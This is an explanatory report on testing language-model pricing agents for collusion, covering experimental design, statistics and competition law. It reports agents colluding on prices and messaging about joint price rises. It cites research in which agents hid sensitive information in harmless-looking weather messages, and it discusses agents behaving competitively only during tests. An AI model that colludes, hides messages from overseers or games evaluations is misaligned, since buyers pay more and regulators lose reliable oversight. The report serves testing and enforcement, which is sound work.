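An unfamiliar rival can either support high prices or undermine them, apparently depending on the algorithm it uses. In a market where the cheaper firm takes all the customers, Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple program that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after no sale. The agent began matching the program's price in period 3, and both reached the highest allowed price by period 21. Against a program that uses the agent's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned, the agent first charged high prices, then gave them up after about 200 periods. The program earned 71 per cent of the profit. Each result comes from one run.

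A tester can use as few as three rivals: a copy of the agent, an agent on another provider's model, and a simple program that undercuts the last price. If the tested wording changes prices against only one of them, the tester should limit the conclusion to markets with that kind of rival.

### Cross the factors

Suppose a tester wants to compare two wordings, two languages and two channel settings on one model. Combining them in every possible way gives eight conditions, or cells. With 20 runs in each cell, the test needs

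2 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 160 runs

Neves and Bussmann reported a cost of $0.18 for a 400-period run with Gemini 2.0 Flash and no messages. At that rate, 160 runs would cost about $29, and somewhat more once half of them include messages. The same test would cost about $240 with Sabiá-3. Time can be a tighter limit than money. Keppo and colleagues needed 48 to 72 hours for a 1,000-period run on their own computers.

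Cells that differ in one factor should match in everything else. Agents that can exchange messages should get the same objective, role and encouragement as agents that can't, with only the text explaining the channel added. Each Portuguese prompt also needs the translation checks described for language comparisons.

The tester should mix runs from different cells in random order, rather than finish one cell before starting the next. Lee collected each condition in two batches on consecutive days with identical settings. The Gemini and GPT market had a collusion index of 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. Chance could explain the gap, since it was the largest in 11 comparisons, but a provider might also have changed a model overnight. If a tester ran all the English cells on one day and the Portuguese cells on the next, either cause could look like an effect of language.

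#### What an interaction means

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. For example, in Neves and Bussmann's single runs with active Gemini agents, Portuguese raised the average price by 0.98 without messages and lowered it by 0.83 with them.

The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −0.83 − 0.98 = −1.81. When an interaction is this large, the tester should report the effect of language separately for each channel setting, because the average effect, here only +0.08, would make language look unimportant.

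An interaction can also come from the limits of the scale. If one wording already brings the collusion index to 0.95, messages can add at most 0.05, but much more under a wording that leaves it at 0.50. Messages would appear to have a smaller effect under the first wording even if agents used them in the same way. Reporting the four averages alongside the interaction lets readers judge whether this happened.

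### Set the number of runs

The number of runs depends on how much results vary between runs and on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a comparison of two groups needs about

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation between runs. As an illustration, take an SD of 0.3 and a difference of 0.2 on the collusion index. The formula gives 35.3, or about 36 runs per group after rounding up and a small correction for estimating the SD from the data.

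In the eight-cell design, the number needed also depends on the question. These figures use the same illustrative SD:

| Question | Runs compared, with 20 per cell | Smallest difference detectable | Runs per cell to detect 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does wording matter on average? | 80 and 80 | 0.13 | 9 |
| Do two particular cells differ? | 20 and 20 | 0.27 | 36 |
| Does the channel change the effect of language? | Four groups of 40 | 0.27 | 36 |
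| Does wording change that interaction? | Eight groups of 20 | 0.53 | about 141 |

Twenty runs per cell are therefore enough to detect average effects but not a moderate interaction. With 36 runs per cell, the test needs 288 runs and costs about $52 at the Gemini rate. Detecting an interaction of this size among all three factors would take more than 1,100 runs, so a tester on a small budget should not make it the main question.

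A pilot is essential because the SD differs so much between models. Based on the variances Lee published, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups would take roughly 15 runs per group with Claude agents, 60 with Gemini, 70 with DeepSeek and 170 with GPT. Ten pilot runs give only a rough estimate of the SD, so the tester should assume a somewhat larger value when choosing the number of runs.

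Extra runs do not solve the problem of testing only one prompt. Suppose the effect of a prompt on the collusion index varies across equally reasonable paraphrases, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two paraphrases chosen at random would typically differ by about 0.2, however many runs the tester completed with each. A tester who compares one English prompt with one Portuguese prompt could measure such a difference precisely and mistake it for an effect of language. Spreading the same number of runs over several paraphrases in each language makes this mistake less likely.

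### Fix the outcome measure in advance

Before the main runs, the tester should choose one main outcome and write down how to calculate it. The price index suits a test of what buyers pay, and the collusion index suits a test of whether firms gain. The results should report both indices, and neither should be capped. With the capped score in *EconEvals*, each of Lee's 14 overpriced GPT runs would count as fully collusive, and a run priced below cost would score the same as a run at the Nash price.

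Sorting runs into categories helps when averages hide different kinds of result. Lee first sets aside overpriced runs, with an average price more than 0.3 above the monopoly price, and runs priced below cost, with an average under 0.95. Lee then classifies the remaining runs by collusion index, as near monopoly at 0.6 or above, near Nash at 0.15 or below, and partial collusion in between. These cut-offs are conventions, so it is important to choose them before seeing the data.

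The written plan should also cover:

- **Run length and outcome window.** Lee averaged the last 50 of 200 periods, after a pilot of 300 periods had given almost identical results. The pilot should include the condition expected to settle most slowly.
- **Stopping.** All runs should have the same length. Lee rejected a rule that ended runs early because it would have missed late changes in price, and would have done so more often for some models than for others.
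- **Invalid answers.** Lee's program reused the firm's last price when it could not read a reply. This happened in 62 of 44,000 GPT decisions and almost never with the other models, so it could not explain GPT's results.
- **The main comparison.** An eight-cell design can test seven effects: three for the separate factors, three for pairs of factors and one for all three together. If none of them is real, the chance of at least one significant result among seven independent tests is about 30 per cent. The tester should name one or two main comparisons and label the others exploratory, or apply a correction for multiple tests.

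### Analyse by run

Periods within a run are too similar to count as separate evidence. Lee divided the last 150 periods of each run into three equal parts and measured how much of the variation in the collusion index came from differences between runs. The share ranged from 75 to 99 per cent. At 97 per cent, the value for Claude markets, the three parts of a run together contain about as much information as 1.02 independent runs.

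Treating periods from the same run as independent observations makes false findings likely. Suppose a tester compares two cells of 20 runs each and counts each of the last 50 periods as an observation, giving 1,000 per cell. If prices barely move within runs, the calculated standard error is about seven times too small. When no real difference exists, the tester would still find a "significant" one about 78 per cent of the time.

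The first step is therefore to reduce every run to one number, such as its average collusion index over the last 50 periods. In the 160-run example, the effect of wording is the average for the 80 runs with one wording minus the average for the 80 with the other.

A permutation test can then show whether chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A program shuffles the wording labels among the 40 runs within each of the four combinations of language and channel, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test does not assume that results follow a bell curve, which is useful when some runs end near the Nash price and others near the monopoly price.

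The tester should also report a confidence interval, because either a small effect or an imprecise test can produce a large p-value. One way to calculate the interval is to redraw 20 runs at random from each cell many times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. A chart with one point per run shows any clusters that the averages hide.

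### Common errors and how to spot them

Most of the following errors are visible in a study's methods or tables, even without the original data.

| Error | How it shows | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Treating periods as independent | The sample has thousands of observations but only a few runs | Reduce each run to one number before testing |
| Picking representative runs | Each condition has one set of results, or the only standard deviations describe price changes within a run | Report every run and the rule for choosing any examples |
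| Counting drift above the monopoly price as collusion | The price index exceeds 1 while the collusion index is low or negative, often with prices still moving | Report both indices and a separate overpriced category |
| Changing persona and channel together | Agents with messages also have a different role or extra encouragement | Compare agents whose instructions differ only in the channel |
| Testing one prompt | A claim about a whole language or model rests on a single text | Use several paraphrases and check that the effect appears across them |
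| Testing only identical agents | Every firm in every market has the same model and instructions | Add at least one market with a different rival |
| Keeping an old benchmark | The number of sellers changes but the Nash price does not | Recalculate both benchmarks for each market |
| Running conditions at different times | Run dates match the conditions being compared | Run all the conditions in random order over the same period |

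## What a test result can support in competition law and policy

Competition law treats rivals that agree on a high price very differently from rivals that independently decide to charge one, even if buyers pay the same. A message channel therefore matters legally even when it barely changes prices, because agents can use it to make an agreement or to tell a rival what they plan to charge.

In a laboratory test, the tester runs every agent, so no firms have made an agreement. The result shows how a pricing system behaves under the tested conditions, but cannot by itself show that a firm broke the law. It is most useful alongside evidence from a real market, such as prices, contracts and message logs.

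### Agreement, concerted practice and parallel pricing

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reminded antitrust lawyers in *Old Crime, New Code* in May 2026 that Section 1 requires a meeting of the minds. When competitors agree to fix prices, courts condemn the agreement under the per se rule, without studying its effect on the market in detail.

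Article 101 of the EU treaty covers both agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. Telling a rival about future prices can be enough, because EU courts presume that a firm that stays in the market takes such information into account. The UK's Chapter I prohibition also covers both categories, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *AI and collusion* (2026).

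Firms are generally allowed to watch their rivals' prices and adapt to them. In 1993, the US Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. That year, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

### High prices without messages

If two firms' agents charge well above the competitive level without ever exchanging a message, like the agents in Fish and colleagues' study, an authority would have evidence of harm to buyers but not of an agreement. It would normally have no case against either firm under Section 1 or Article 101.

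The firms might use the laboratory result in their defence. If agents reach high prices on their own in a test, high prices in the market are weaker evidence that anyone agreed on them.

The legal position changes if the firms are also linked through a shared pricing model. Glad gives the example of two competitors that adopt the same model, feed it non-public data and follow its recommendations. If each firm understood that its data would shape the other's recommendations, the arrangement could amount to an agreement between them.

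Lawyers compare such an arrangement to a wheel, with the software as the hub, each firm's contract with the supplier as a spoke and the agreement among competitors as the rim. US cases have depended on whether there was an agreement among competitors. In 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing claim against users of Yardi's software to proceed, while courts in Nevada and New Jersey dismissed two claims about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other.

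Testers can run the shared model with and without each firm's confidential data. If prices rise only when the model has both firms' data, the result supports the claim that pooling the data raised prices, but it does not show that the firms understood this.

Data could also pass between firms through training. Glad notes that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms. Fish and colleagues ruled out this route by excluding their agents' queries from training. Other testers should do the same, and deployers should check what their contracts allow.

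In the UK, high prices could still lead to action even if the pricing agents exchanged no messages. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether firms reached an understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit. The remedy would address how the market works, and the CMA would not need to prove that a particular firm had broken the law.

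### High prices with messages

Messages between pricing agents can supply the missing evidence of an agreement. *Position* argues that authorities could readily prosecute under current law if two firms' chatbots emailed each other about an agreement to raise prices. The case would be strongest if the log contained a proposal and an acceptance, followed by matching price changes.

Comparing agents with and without the messaging channel can help to estimate how much the agreement cost buyers. In the linear market, GPT-4 agents charged about 7 without messages and 8 with them, so the messages added about 1 to the price. Measuring from the Nash price of 6 would double the overcharge, because it would include tacit collusion that was probably lawful. With each firm selling 600 units at a price of 8, the estimated overcharge per firm per period is about 600 from the no-message price and 1,200 from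 the Nash price.

The most obvious defendants are the firms that deployed the agents, but an authority may also have to show what their staff knew. Glad thinks intent lies in a person's decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. A firm that knowingly uses an agent to coordinate with its rivals is therefore in the same position as one that sends an employee to do so. The speech does not settle what happens if a firm merely tells an agent to maximise profit, gives it an email account and never reads the messages.

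EU law offers a partial analogy. In the Eturas case, the administrator of a travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that they knew. Courts would have to decide whether an agent's receipt of a message counts as its deployer's knowledge. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors support holding firms responsible, because they treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control.

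A deployer's own tests can become evidence of what it knew. If its agents fixed prices over a message channel in a trial and the deployer left the channel open, it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee the same behaviour in the market.

Other companies could also face liability. The CMA warns that pricing consultants may be breaking the law if they help rivals exchange sensitive information or use one rival's confidential data to advise another. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model is further removed from the market, and a high collusion index in a test would not show that the developer joined an agreement.

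### Collusive talk with competitive prices

Gemini agents in the experiment by Neves and Bussmann discussed joint price increases, yet one pair ended with median prices below the Nash level. If real competitors' agents did this, the firms deploying them could still be liable despite the competitive prices. Under the per se rule, an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails. EU law likewise treats price-fixing as a restriction by object, so an authority does not have to prove that prices rose.

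The prices could still be evidence that one agent made a proposal and the other never accepted it, and they would reduce any claim for damages. In Eturas, the Court of Justice accepted that an agency could rebut the presumption by showing that it had systematically given discounts above the cap. A deployer could similarly point to a record of undercutting the price its agent had discussed.

Under EU and UK law, exchanging plans could be a problem even without an agreed price. The CMA considers information competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. A message announcing the next price increase, like one a Gemini agent sent, seems to fit this description.

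An authority should also look at why the agents were communicating. Neves and Bussmann encouraged their agents to discuss anything that might maximise profit. A deployer that gave its agent this instruction and a way to communicate with a competitor would itself have arranged the contact. The instruction might be stronger evidence against the deployer than anything the agents wrote.

### What US authorities and California's law cover

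Glad presented his remarks as questions the division is considering, not as a theory it will use to bring charges. He said prosecutors can still bring criminal charges when they can prove an agreement, whatever software the competitors used. He also rejected "The model did it" as an answer to questions about compliance.

The division has so far used civil tools against shared pricing software. In November 2025, it settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage must use only rental data at least 12 months old, report prices for areas no smaller than a state and accept a court-appointed monitor. These conditions restrict the exchange of competitors' data but do not ban algorithmic pricing. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that, in an earlier case, the division argued that the per se rule can apply to competitors that jointly use a common algorithm, even if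 they don't always use it in the same way.

California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, this means any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Public data counts as competitor data, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law also prohibits coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

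California's law does not cover a firm's own proprietary pricing tool, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Its application is less clear when two firms separately rent the same language model, write their own prompts and give it each other's public prices, because the firms share the model but not the complete pricing system. Even if a court found a common algorithm, the law's main prohibition would still require a conspiracy.

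AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). Under California's antitrust law, they now need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. A test in which messages raise prices might help at that stage, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove the agreement later. Adams James, Ohana and Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763* that other states and cities have concentrated on residential rents.

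### What other authorities have said

The CMA gives deployers the most direct advice, suggesting that firms using language models consider "linguistic stress testing prompts" and explicit anti-collusion constraints. Stress testing fits the evidence that small changes in wording can move prices. Anti-collusion constraints need testing before use. In *Position*, telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90. The collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but only because the agents priced too high to profit from the increase.

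The CMA is also investigating the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott on suspicion of sharing sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. This case concerns data passing through a third party, not agents that learn to coordinate on their own.

Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the European Commission has indicated it is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing. The CMA cites two papers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published in 2017 and 2023, before the main experiments on language-model pricing.

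Neves and Bussmann work for the Cerebro Project at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. They propose simulation as a tool for authorities, but their paper received no institutional funding and does not set out CADE policy.

None of these statements describes an authority testing language models as pricing agents before firms use them. The CMA comes closest, because it screens markets for algorithmic collusion and has the expertise to investigate how algorithmic systems behave and how people use them. But screening starts from what has already happened in a market, while a model test can reveal a risk before anyone buys at the resulting price.

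### Certification before deployment

*Position* proposes that AI agents with chain-of-thought reasoning should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. It argues that current law depends on evidence of agreement or intent, and such agents may not leave any. A firm's prompt can be innocent, and the agent's reasoning can look the same whether it prices competitively or collusively, so only the agent's behaviour can show the risk.

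*Position* also answers the objection that tacit collusion is lawful when people do it. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and authorities find it hard to verify. If agents can do it easily, that reason no longer applies. The paper therefore proposes that the law presume that a firm using such an agent intends to collude, and require the firm to show that its agent prices competitively.

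The proposed certificate would have several conditions:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- Examiners measure prices and profits, and require rational pricing near the Nash level. An agent that loses money by overpricing does not pass.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as rivals known to collude or compete.
- The certificate applies to one prompt template. Adding a system prompt, fine-tuning the model or altering its internal activations makes it void.

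An agent might also recognise the test and behave competitively only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions only during tests. *Position* suggests using probes of a model's internal activity to detect this, because the model's written reasoning may not reveal it.

Results differ between models, which supports testing each one but not presuming guilt on the assumption that every reasoning agent will collude. The main experiments in *Position* used a 7-billion-parameter model in a simple duopoly, and the paper reports that prompts against collusion worked better with GPT-5.4. In *EconEvals*, GPT-5 agents priced almost competitively without any such prompt.

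Certification could also be burdensome, because a firm that edits its prompt every week would need a new certificate each time unless the certificate covered a range of prompts. A broad certificate would be cheaper but less reliable, since a change of language or rival can alter the test result. *Position* does not settle how broad a certificate should be.

### Monitoring, prompt rules and waiting

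An authority that monitors market outcomes does not need to predict how an agent will behave. It observes real firms, with their mix of models and human decisions. *Position* objects that prices can be high for lawful reasons, such as a small number of suppliers, and that an authority may be unable to attribute high prices to collusion. This is a serious obstacle to fining a firm, but it matters less for market investigations of the kind the CMA can conduct.

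Regulating prompts has become harder to defend as a simple solution. In the 2024 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues suggested that the terminology in instructions might need to be regulated. The August 2026 version puts more emphasis on the difficulty of doing so. It describes merchants who don't want to collude, and may even ask a model for reassurance, but still end up with collusive prices. A regulator who inspected their prompts for bad intentions would find none.

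A list of forbidden phrases would have a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* reports an experiment in which even neutral wording about efficiency sometimes sped up collusion, possibly because dividing the market looked like the efficient solution. A regulator could not realistically ban firms from asking for efficiency. Requiring firms to test and record their prompts seems more practical than dictating the wording.

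Sceptics argue that laboratory collusion is too fragile to justify new rules, because real markets have changing demand, different costs and unfamiliar competitors. The CMA cites the finding by Keppo and colleagues that more numerous and diverse agents can reduce the risk. *Position* replies that stable competitors and predictable seasons in real markets also help firms coordinate. Neither argument settles the matter, because some mixed markets in Lee's experiment stayed close to full collusion. Fragility is a reason to test realistic mixtures of agents before deciding how widely a rule should apply.

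### What a regulator can conclude from a test

If an agent passes a collusion test with one English prompt and no messages, the result applies only to those conditions. It does not show that the underlying model would also pass if another firm instructed it in Portuguese and connected it to email. A regulator should ask for tests that use the deployer's actual prompts, languages, data, communication channels, model version and reasoning setting.

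Even under the right conditions, a test may include too few runs to show that collusion is rare. If all 20 runs end with competitive prices, the true share of collusive runs could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the share is below 1 per cent, a tester would need about 299 runs, none of them collusive. At the $0.18 per run that Neves and Bussmann paid for Gemini, these would cost about $54.

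A pricing agent that fails a test has not been proven to cause harm in a real market. The tester knows the demand formula and can calculate the Nash price, while an authority has to estimate both from incomplete data. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market lacks many real-world complexities. Failing the test can still justify requesting a firm's records, monitoring its prices more closely or requiring changes before deployment.

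### Who should hold the logs

Automated pricing can leave more evidence than a conversation between executives. Glad points out that queries to a language model leave logs and that changes to its settings leave timestamps. These records help only if someone keeps them, and they may be spread across several companies.

| Record | Who should keep it | Why an investigator would need it |
|---|---|---|
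| Full prompts, replies, notes and prices | Deployer | To see what the firm asked for and what the agent did |
| Messages sent and received | Deployer and channel operator | To compare two copies and detect deletions |
| Model version and settings | Deployer and model provider | To repeat the test on the same system |
| Human edits and approvals | Deployer | To establish what staff knew and decided |

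The deployer should have the main responsibility, because it chooses the instructions and benefits from the prices. A second copy of the messages protects against a firm deleting incriminating ones. Authorities do not need to collect all these records routinely, but they should be able to obtain them when an investigation begins.

Firms should not publish these logs or share them with competitors. A prompt or private plan can reveal how a firm will respond to a price cut, which would make coordination easier. The 2024 version of the paper by Fish and colleagues quotes a law firm's advice that even public information about a pricing algorithm could look like a signal to competitors.

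Message logs may also contain hidden communication. The CMA cites research in which agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. Investigators should therefore compare messages with the prices that followed, even when the text seems unrelated to the market.

With complete logs, an expert could also apply the implantation method to a real case by removing a rival's message and checking whether the agent's next price changes. The test could not show how the real rival would have reacted to the new price, so the expert would still need a model of the market to estimate the effect on later prices.
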